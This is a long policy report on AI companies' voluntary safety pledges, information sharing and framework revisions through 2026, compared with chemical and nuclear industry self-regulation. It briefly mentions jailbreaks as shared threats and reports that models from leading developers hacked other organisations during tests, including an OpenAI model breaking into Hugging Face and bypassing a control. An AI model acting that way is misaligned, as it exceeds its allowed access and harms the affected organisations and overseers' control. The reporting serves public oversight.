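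- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) or ways to corrupt training data;
- threats from people who try to gain access to models or manipulate them, including clues that help identify an attacker;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

If engineers at one member company discover a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, they can send the prompt to the other five companies, which can check whether it works on their models and block it. Publishing the prompt would also warn companies outside the Forum, but anyone could then misuse it before every company had fixed its models.

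The agreement is voluntary, so the company in this example could keep the discovery to itself. Companies that receive information may use it only for purposes related to safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine such purposes, including improving safeguards, testing models and planning responses to incidents.

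Competition law and trade secrets help to explain these limits. A warning that an unreleased model has become good at hacking also reveals to rivals how advanced the model is. Companies that discussed their products freely might end up coordinating release dates or prices, which competition law restricts. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with that law. It has described the agreement's scope but does not appear to have published the text.

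Governments and civil society groups have no access to the companies' private channel. In February 2026 the Forum planned to test sharing information with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still exploring how to share it with governments. Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in June that he had joined the Forum because the public and policymakers would need trusted channels for learning about AI risks. The Forum publishes briefs for both groups.

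### Has sharing changed what a company does?

There is no documented case of a named member changing a model or procedure because of something another member shared. In the nearest example, which predates the agreement, Anthropic had published several jailbreaks and OpenAI had published reports on people who misused its models, and the Forum helped alert researchers at the other companies. The Forum did not report what those researchers did next.

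The Forum later wrote with more confidence but hardly more detail. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the channel to develop test data and guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May it wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it identified no company, flaw or improvement.

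These statements are some evidence that the companies use the channel, but they come from an organisation that wants more companies to join, and outsiders cannot check them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks and grades developers on safety, called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear".

The case for secrecy is still strong. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that developers can manage risks better when they learn about new dangers from one another. Companies will share less if they expect a warning to lead to a fine, a lawsuit or an advantage for a competitor. The Forum therefore recommends that taking part in a sharing scheme should not in itself create a duty to report to regulators.

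That protection means six companies could know about a serious weakness while the public and the authorities do not. The Forum responds that governments need a separate system of incident reporting, with clear rules about what a company must disclose. This is reasonable where such a system exists and works. But the Forum also wants voluntary channels to handle near misses and early warning signs, which are often the best chance to act before anyone gets hurt.

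The Forum could keep the details of a jailbreak secret and still publish how many warnings members sent each year, how many led to a fix and how long the fixes took. Even the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which discloses little about what its members do with shared material, publishes the size of its database. The Frontier Model Forum has published no comparable figures. It could also describe individual cases once the companies had fixed the flaw.

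### Technical reports and the members' own policies

Most of the Forum's technical reports concern frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In 2025 the Forum published reports on testing for such capabilities, deciding which risks are too high, reducing those risks and using outside assessors. A fifth report, in February 2026, covered advanced cyber risks. The Forum's shorter briefs that year dealt with newer subjects, including the security of AI agents and whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning.

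In its annual report, the Forum claims "a key role in pioneering" the frameworks. The dates only partly support this. By April 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* was already discussing the safety levels and preparedness policies that developers had adopted. The Forum didn't publish its first brief on what a framework should contain until November 2024. It may have influenced earlier drafts through private meetings, but its published advice came too late to shape the first frameworks.

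Later similarities between the Forum's advice and its members' frameworks would also be hard to interpret, because the Forum bases its advice on what members already do. It described the contents of its April 2025 report on testing as "a snapshot of current practices". A member's framework may match that report because the member followed it, or because the report described the member's existing practices. Better evidence would be a company that changed its framework after a report came out and credited the Forum, as Meta's researchers credited the Partnership on AI when they released OPT-175B. The annual report contains no such example.

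New developers can use a written account of current practice to learn what the leading companies do, and regulators can use it as a starting point for rules. But it is unlikely to make those companies do more than they already do.

### Plans for a stronger body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the Forum's founders, now want another organisation to set standards. OpenAI announced on 15 September 2026 that they were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

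The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers and can fine or bar them from the business. The new authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Nobody had yet said what it could do to a company that ignored its standards. The three companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

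The proposed authority might also work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The founders had not decided who could join, and they did not expect to assess Meta's models in the first round.

One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies when the public is worried. The remark is anonymous and second-hand. But the plan suggests that three of the Forum's four founders see a need for testing standards and certified auditors that the Forum has not met.

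## Safety pledges to governments from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 governments began asking AI companies directly for safety pledges. The companies made these in three main rounds: to the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at meetings in Washington, Paris and Britain in the autumn of 2026. Many of these pledges are more specific than the Partnership on AI's tenets, and some have deadlines. The Seoul deadline seems to have led several companies to publish safety policies for the first time. But companies write those policies themselves and can change them, as three leading developers have done.

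### The eight White House promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence of what all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024.

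| Promise, in brief | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1. Have staff and outside experts try to make models misbehave before release ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| 3. Protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft | 17% or 23% |
| 4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 34% |
| 5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
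| 6. Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| 7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| 8. Use AI on society's greatest challenges and help people understand it | 35% |

The third promise has two scores because Palantir, a data analysis company, gets 0% in the paper's text but 100% in the detailed results. Companies did worst on this promise by either score.

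Two researchers separately scored every company on each of the 30 indicators and gave a source for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

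The 92% score for labelling was raised by companies that had nothing to label. Half the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, and most of them got full marks. The eight that did averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise. But companies earned points for having a labelling method and working on standards, and the scores did not measure whether labels reached viewers. When Indicator checked in October 2025, platforms labelled only a third of its AI-generated posts.

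Some indicators were so broad that a company could earn the point while doing things that seemed to conflict with the indicator's purpose. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

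The July 2023 commitments also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4, so the first seven companies could release weaker models without any obligations under them. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best existing model.

### What public evidence can show

Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything, so a low score on another promise does not prove that a company broke it. This caveat matters most for the promise to secure model weights, since describing defences in detail could help a thief. Even so, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored 67% on that promise, which suggests that other companies could disclose more without much danger.

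Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for low scores on the fourth promise, because a company that offers rewards for reporting flaws wants outsiders to know about the rewards. Eight of the 16 companies still scored zero. Salesforce said it had kept this promise because it already paid people who found security flaws, but Wang and colleagues gave the company no points because it did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

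Companies' own accounts of their compliance are therefore a poor substitute for outside scoring. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that was not public. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Other companies could easily do the same, but outsiders would still need to check these pages.

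The scores do not measure how much the White House changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. The White House had first approached the companies most involved in frontier AI, which were also the most likely to have safety teams.

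### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories came from more countries than the White House group and included Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain:

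- how the company would assess severe risks, including before releasing a model;
- the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- how the company would keep risks below those thresholds;
- what it would do if it could not, which in the extreme meant not developing or releasing the model at all.

Suppose a company decides that a model must not give a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon. It would test for this ability during development. If the model had it, the company would add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and test again. If the safeguards failed, it would have to withhold the model. But the company itself chooses the threshold, designs the tests and judges the results.

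Outsiders could check this promise because it specified who had to do what, and by when. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline.

| Result | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework by around the deadline | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Published a draft on time and the final version late | 1 | xAI |
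| Not in METR's count | 8 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

xAI wrote in its February draft that it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that date too and published the final policy in August 2025. METR's December 2025 review again covered the same 12 companies. Some of the other eight may have published general accounts of their safety work that METR did not count as frameworks, so the last row does not prove that they published nothing.

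The dates of the frameworks are some of the best evidence that a voluntary pledge changed what companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge cannot explain those. Magic and Naver published theirs later in 2024. The other seven, including those of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, came out in February 2025, around the deadline. Some of these companies might have written a framework anyway to prepare for European law, but that law did not require one in February 2025, so the deadline best explains the timing.

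Publishing a framework does not show that a company will follow it when a model is ready and competitors are about to release theirs.

### Disputes over late safety documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Within days it opened the model to all users of its Gemini app. It published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and more detail at the end of the month.

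Google told TechCrunch that the March version was "experimental" and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It said it had already tested the model for safety. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that outside testers had also checked Gemini 2.5.

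The politicians had a good argument but not a conclusive one. In Seoul, the companies promised to be open about how they carried out their frameworks and to explain how outsiders took part in assessing risks, but they did not promise to do so on the day of a release. Google could therefore keep to the wording and still leave the public without the information when it was most useful. Calling a model "experimental" doesn't help users much either, because its dangers depend on what it can do and who can use it.

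Other companies have relied on similar distinctions. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report and said the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and did not publish its model card until August. OpenAI's reason was more defensible, since it already had more capable models on the market. Both cases show that a company can avoid a reporting duty if it decides which models count and when the duty begins.

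### How three companies rewrote their frameworks

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google in May 2024. All three have since changed their policies substantially.

| Company and date | Weaker or more conditional | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones; no longer tracks persuasion as a severe risk | Publishes reports on safeguards as well as capabilities |
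| Google, February and September 2025 | Adopting the measures may depend on whether other developers do so | Covers harmful manipulation and models that resist human control; reviews some large internal uses |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No longer promises to stop on its own if its safety measures fall behind | Publishes regular risk reports and a safety roadmap; some reports go to outside reviewers |

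Under its new exception, OpenAI could relax a safeguard only after confirming that the risks had really changed, publicly announcing the change and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and into its ordinary rules for users, which restrict political campaigning, for example. Those rules are a reasonable way to deal with a political advertiser, but a very persuasive model no longer triggers the framework's tests and thresholds.

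Google's reason was that one careful company cannot protect the public if others release equally dangerous models without safeguards. It made its first revision in February 2025, on the same day it dropped its list of prohibited uses for AI. The September revision was mostly stricter. Google added a threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. It also extended its safety reviews to some models that only its staff would use, because a model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it.

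Anthropic made the largest change. In 2023 it had promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In May 2025, just before applying a stricter level of protection to a new model, it narrowed the range of insiders its security had to protect against. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the toughest measures are now in the second group.

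Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors kept going. Anthropic also argued that some of the security it had planned was probably impossible without government help. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told the magazine that methods for assessing and reducing risks were not keeping up with the models' abilities.

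All three companies gave versions of the same reason, the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues had described in 2019. The argument is plausible, but it applied just as much when the companies made their original promises. A safety promise that a company keeps only while its rivals keep theirs protects the public least when competition is fiercest, which is when the company has the strongest reason to cut corners.

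The additions are still useful because an outsider can learn more from a detailed risk report every few months than from an untested promise to pause. The companies now disclose somewhat more about risks but promise less about what they will do if those risks prove unacceptable.

### How the rewrite changed one threshold

One danger Anthropic's policy covers is that AI could greatly speed up AI research. Progress might then become too fast for anyone, including the company, to test each new model properly. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such an acceleration.

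The 2025 version of the policy had a similar threshold. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have needed security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the model, and it expected to need a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Under the February 2026 rewrite, when a model reached a threshold, Anthropic mainly had to explain the risks and its response in its published reports. It did not automatically have to stop training or withhold a model.

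### Where the law now backs a pledge

Companies now have legal reasons to do several of the things they promised voluntarily.

- **European Union.** The AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A code of practice, published that July, describes how they can comply. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and asks for a written framework, a report on each model and notice of serious incidents. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
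- **California.** Since January 2026 large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, contains similar duties and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

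These laws make it harder to give companies credit for keeping their word. A framework published in February 2025 is evidence that a company was honoring its Seoul commitments, because no law yet required one, but keeping a framework in place in December 2026 is much weaker evidence, since dropping it would be illegal in California. The laws also apply to some companies that ignored the pledge. For example, Mistral was missing from METR's count, but it signed the European code and so accepted a duty to write a framework.

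Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which had signed the Washington and Seoul pledges, refused to sign the code and complained of legal uncertainty.

The Californian law lets each developer decide most of what its framework contains. A developer may lower its own standards, but it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The state can therefore punish a developer for breaking its current promises, but can do little if the developer weakens them first. The law could also discourage companies from writing ambitious frameworks, because a court could now penalize them for breaking any precise promise.

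In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that the model's hacking ability should have triggered extra safeguards under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI said the framework required those safeguards only when such a model could also act independently over long periods, and that this wording had been ambiguous. Before 2026 this early dispute would have been only about a broken promise, but it is now also a legal matter for California's attorney general.

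People harmed by AI systems can also try to use older laws. After an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lawyers filed a class action under California's computer fraud law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic also warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Fear of such claims may improve safety more than some of the pledges do, though it also gives companies a reason to disclose less.

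### The White House accord of September 2026

The Hugging Face break-in was one of several incidents that led to a new round of promises. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had admitted that their models hacked other organisations during what should have been controlled tests. On 21 September, a group of over 20 countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, said that developers of the most advanced models should have to test them and submit to independent review.

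Eight days later Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. It is less than 400 words long. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes four sets of practices:

1. internal controls that track what models can do in areas such as biology, and that stop them from hacking;
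2. a dedicated team to run those controls;
3. an external auditor to check that the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board to review the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes problems.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Administration officials and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped shape the text. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Both companies had made the White House and Seoul commitments and belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

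The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the six companies accepted the dates below after meeting the administration's AI task force. The White House listed SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as the sixth company. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the full list.

| Deadline | Promise | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Partly. A company could give an existing team a new name. |
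| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Hardly, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of directors to meet and check the company's compliance | Partly. A company that only aims to meet can miss the date without breaking its word. |

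These dates make the accord much easier to test than it was in September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Another hacking incident would show that a company had not achieved this outcome. But the January deadline requires only that minimum standards exist, and each company can decide how strict its own will be.

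It is too early to judge compliance, because the first deadline was still more than three weeks away when Stan published the list on 6 December. The government had at least set up a task force to follow the matter, and Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter in October. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

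Even perfect compliance in January would be only modest evidence that the accord had changed anything, because Deutscher notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. The leading developers already had controls meant to stop models from hacking, and OpenAI's model bypassed one of them in the Hugging Face incident. A new auditor might find such weaknesses earlier, so auditing is the part of the accord most likely to make a difference. Companies without a regular outside evaluator have the most to gain from it.

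### Who checks the companies

Each company will hire its own auditor, as listed companies do with the accountants who examine their books. Those accountants work to legal standards and can lose their licence, but AI auditing has no equivalent yet, which is one reason OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want a new standards body to certify auditors. The accord also sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could keep its December promise by signing a contract and then wait a long time for the first result. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the public may never see them.

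The government could provide a second check through the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the centre's independence is in doubt. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that White House officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to them. The administration presents the accord as a success, so it has an interest in good news about it.

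Supporters argue that the government gets more from AI companies by working with them than by regulating them. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president made this case on the day of the signing. Trump told reporters that the models were so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to examine. He also called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks went further, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

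Some of the signatories were less enthusiastic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. Elon Musk of xAI said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The accord may be weaker than Musk suggested, since each company arranges the assessment of its own work.

Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted by New Vision, asked who would punish a company that broke the accord. He thought audits were its strongest element but would not prevent incidents. He also said companies could not simply dismiss voluntary codes while demands for regulation were growing. This last point fits the record so far, because the threat of a law gives companies a practical reason to keep their promises. If that threat disappeared, companies might be much less likely to honor the accord.

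Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the whole approach. Duball quotes him as saying that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Liability makes a company pay for harm even if nobody foresaw the exact failure. But a court case comes after the harm, and money cannot undo the worst disasters, so liability works best alongside testing.

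The companies have sometimes accepted a role for government. In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed an order from Trump on reviewing frontier models. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories of the September accord also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, but they did not say which steps or when.

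### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed. The companies promised outside testing and mechanisms for shutting models down, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Macron also announced commitments to share warnings after serious incidents.

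The outside testing could be more useful to the public than the White House accord's audits, because Macron described the aim as independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models. But the signatories did not agree on a shared limit for risk, so two companies could find the same dangerous ability in the same test, make opposite decisions about release, and both say they had kept the promise. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. LawZero, the safety organisation founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, supported it.

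Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris, and Microsoft did the reverse. The US Treasury secretary joined the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. Each pledge leaves out at least one large developer that the signatories must compete with, which makes it hard to use either one to solve a collective action problem.

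The third promise of the season is the vaguest. In September, King Charles invited AI leaders, including Huang and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, held confidential talks with the participants and published ten principles on 4 December. The principles, summarised in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), include that AI should serve people and the environment and be safe, honest and transparent by design. They also include that humans should remain accountable where the stakes are highest, and that developers should be cautious with the most advanced systems.

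The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others had helped to develop the principles. Ditchley (2026) lists those companies, along with Microsoft and Amazon, as having taken part, which does not mean they signed. Ditchley set no deadlines and named nobody to check compliance. It said it did not intend the principles as a system of regulation and hoped they would help people to "ask the right questions".

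| | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Six signatories | Ten signatories | Participants, with no list of signatories |
| Main promise | Controls, a safety team, an auditor and a board committee | Shutdown mechanisms and outside testing | Ten general values |
| Deadline | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None announced | None |
| Who checks | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | Outside testers | Nobody named |

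The Dumfries House Principles closely resemble the Partnership on AI's tenets of 2016. Both endorse fair benefits, openness and accountability in terms that almost any company could accept. George Osborne of OpenAI welcomed the principles and said that those building AI must "ensure that safety sets the pace of progress". Taken literally, this would require OpenAI to slow down whenever its safety work fell behind, but the principles contain no test for deciding when that has happened.

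## What voluntary codes did in the chemical and nuclear industries

There are too few AI consortia, and their members are too unusual, to test statistically what voluntary codes achieve with any reliability. Two older industries offer better evidence because researchers could count harm or warning signs for years. American chemical companies adopted a joint code in 1989, and studies found no sign that it reduced their pollution. After an accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect their plants. The plants became much more reliable, but a government regulator was also tightening its rules at the time.

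### The promises of Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. According to King and Lenox, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so even a careful company could do little to repair its reputation alone.

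The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded with Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes of practice, which covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, emergency planning, transport and customers' use of products. Each company set its own targets, much as AI developers now set the thresholds in their safety frameworks. It also assessed its own progress in an annual report that its chief executive signed. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox published their study in 2000.

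### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987, American factories have had to tell the government how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry. A plant that released the equivalent of 130 pounds would count as dirtier than expected if similar plants typically released 100.

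By this measure, members were dirtier than non-members when the programme began. This is weak evidence of adverse selection, in which dirty companies join for cover, because many members had joined the association before it imposed the code on them. King and Lenox also found no rush of dirty companies into the programme later.

The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

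Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to separate the code's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that influences whether a company joins but does not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure on its New Jersey plant might make Dow more likely to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant under the code even though nothing had changed in Louisiana. If plants like the Louisiana one become cleaner than similar plants outside the programme, the code is probably the reason.

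The study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so joining offset nearly four years of that decline.

The method would give the wrong answer if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, but that error would make the code look better than it was. The size of the increase is less certain. In the draft, which covered fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction in pollution per employee, and an increase of 7% to 9% only in some versions of the analysis. The evidence that the code failed to reduce pollution is stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

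King and Lenox suggest how a code could do harm. If every company can display the same badge, outsiders find it harder to identify the worst ones, so members may feel less pressure and make less effort.

Members did better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that implied savings of $180 million a year. Members may have done better on accidents because an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, while most of the cost of pollution falls on other people, so companies had more to gain from following the code's advice on accidents.

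### Outside certification

King and Lenox thought that a code without penalties needed informed outsiders to check and punish members. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay for Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. He also thought programmes needed pressure from campaigners or the threat of a law.

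In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the trade association responded to the criticism by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and introduced a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to obtain outside certification.

Two studies used data from 1996 to 2010 to compare members with non-members before and after third-party certification was introduced. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious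 they were. Certification may have had a small benefit that the studies could not detect, but it clearly did not make the programme much more effective.

One plausible reason is that a certifier can approve a company's management system without requiring it to release less pollution. The auditors AI companies have promised to hire under the White House accord could have the same problem if they check that controls exist but don't test whether models still misbehave.

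The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes its members' progress. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and outside checks at nearly 1,200 facilities. It does not compare members with similar non-members.

### How nuclear operators policed one another

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and within about a year every US utility that operated or was building a nuclear plant had joined. One utility's chief executive told his peers that each company was "a hostage of every other licensee", because another accident anywhere could close them all. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth study of the institute, Rees judged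 it a surprising success.

INPO was far larger than any of the AI consortia. By 1985 it had more than 400 employees and an annual budget of $44 million, according to *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996).

INPO's main tool is the peer review, in which its inspectors visit a plant and assess the staff, equipment, procedures and management. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, put the total at more than 1,200 reviews since 1980, or over 16 per plant, which is roughly one every two years.

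INPO also grades the plants and shows the results to all the chief executives at a private annual meeting. One chief executive told Rees how the president of INPO listed the companies by name on a screen, starting with the best. Those with the lowest grades had to sit through a frank discussion of their problems. The executive called this "management by embarrassment".

INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers, but Rees found that the inspectors softened their language because chief executives worried about who might read the reports. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, and its former chief executive James Ellis said that discussions became more candid. This gives some support to the Frontier Model Forum's case for a private channel, although INPO also had inspectors who could see for themselves what a company was doing.

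Poor grades can also raise insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual insurer, so its policyholders can vote on its board. It sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*.

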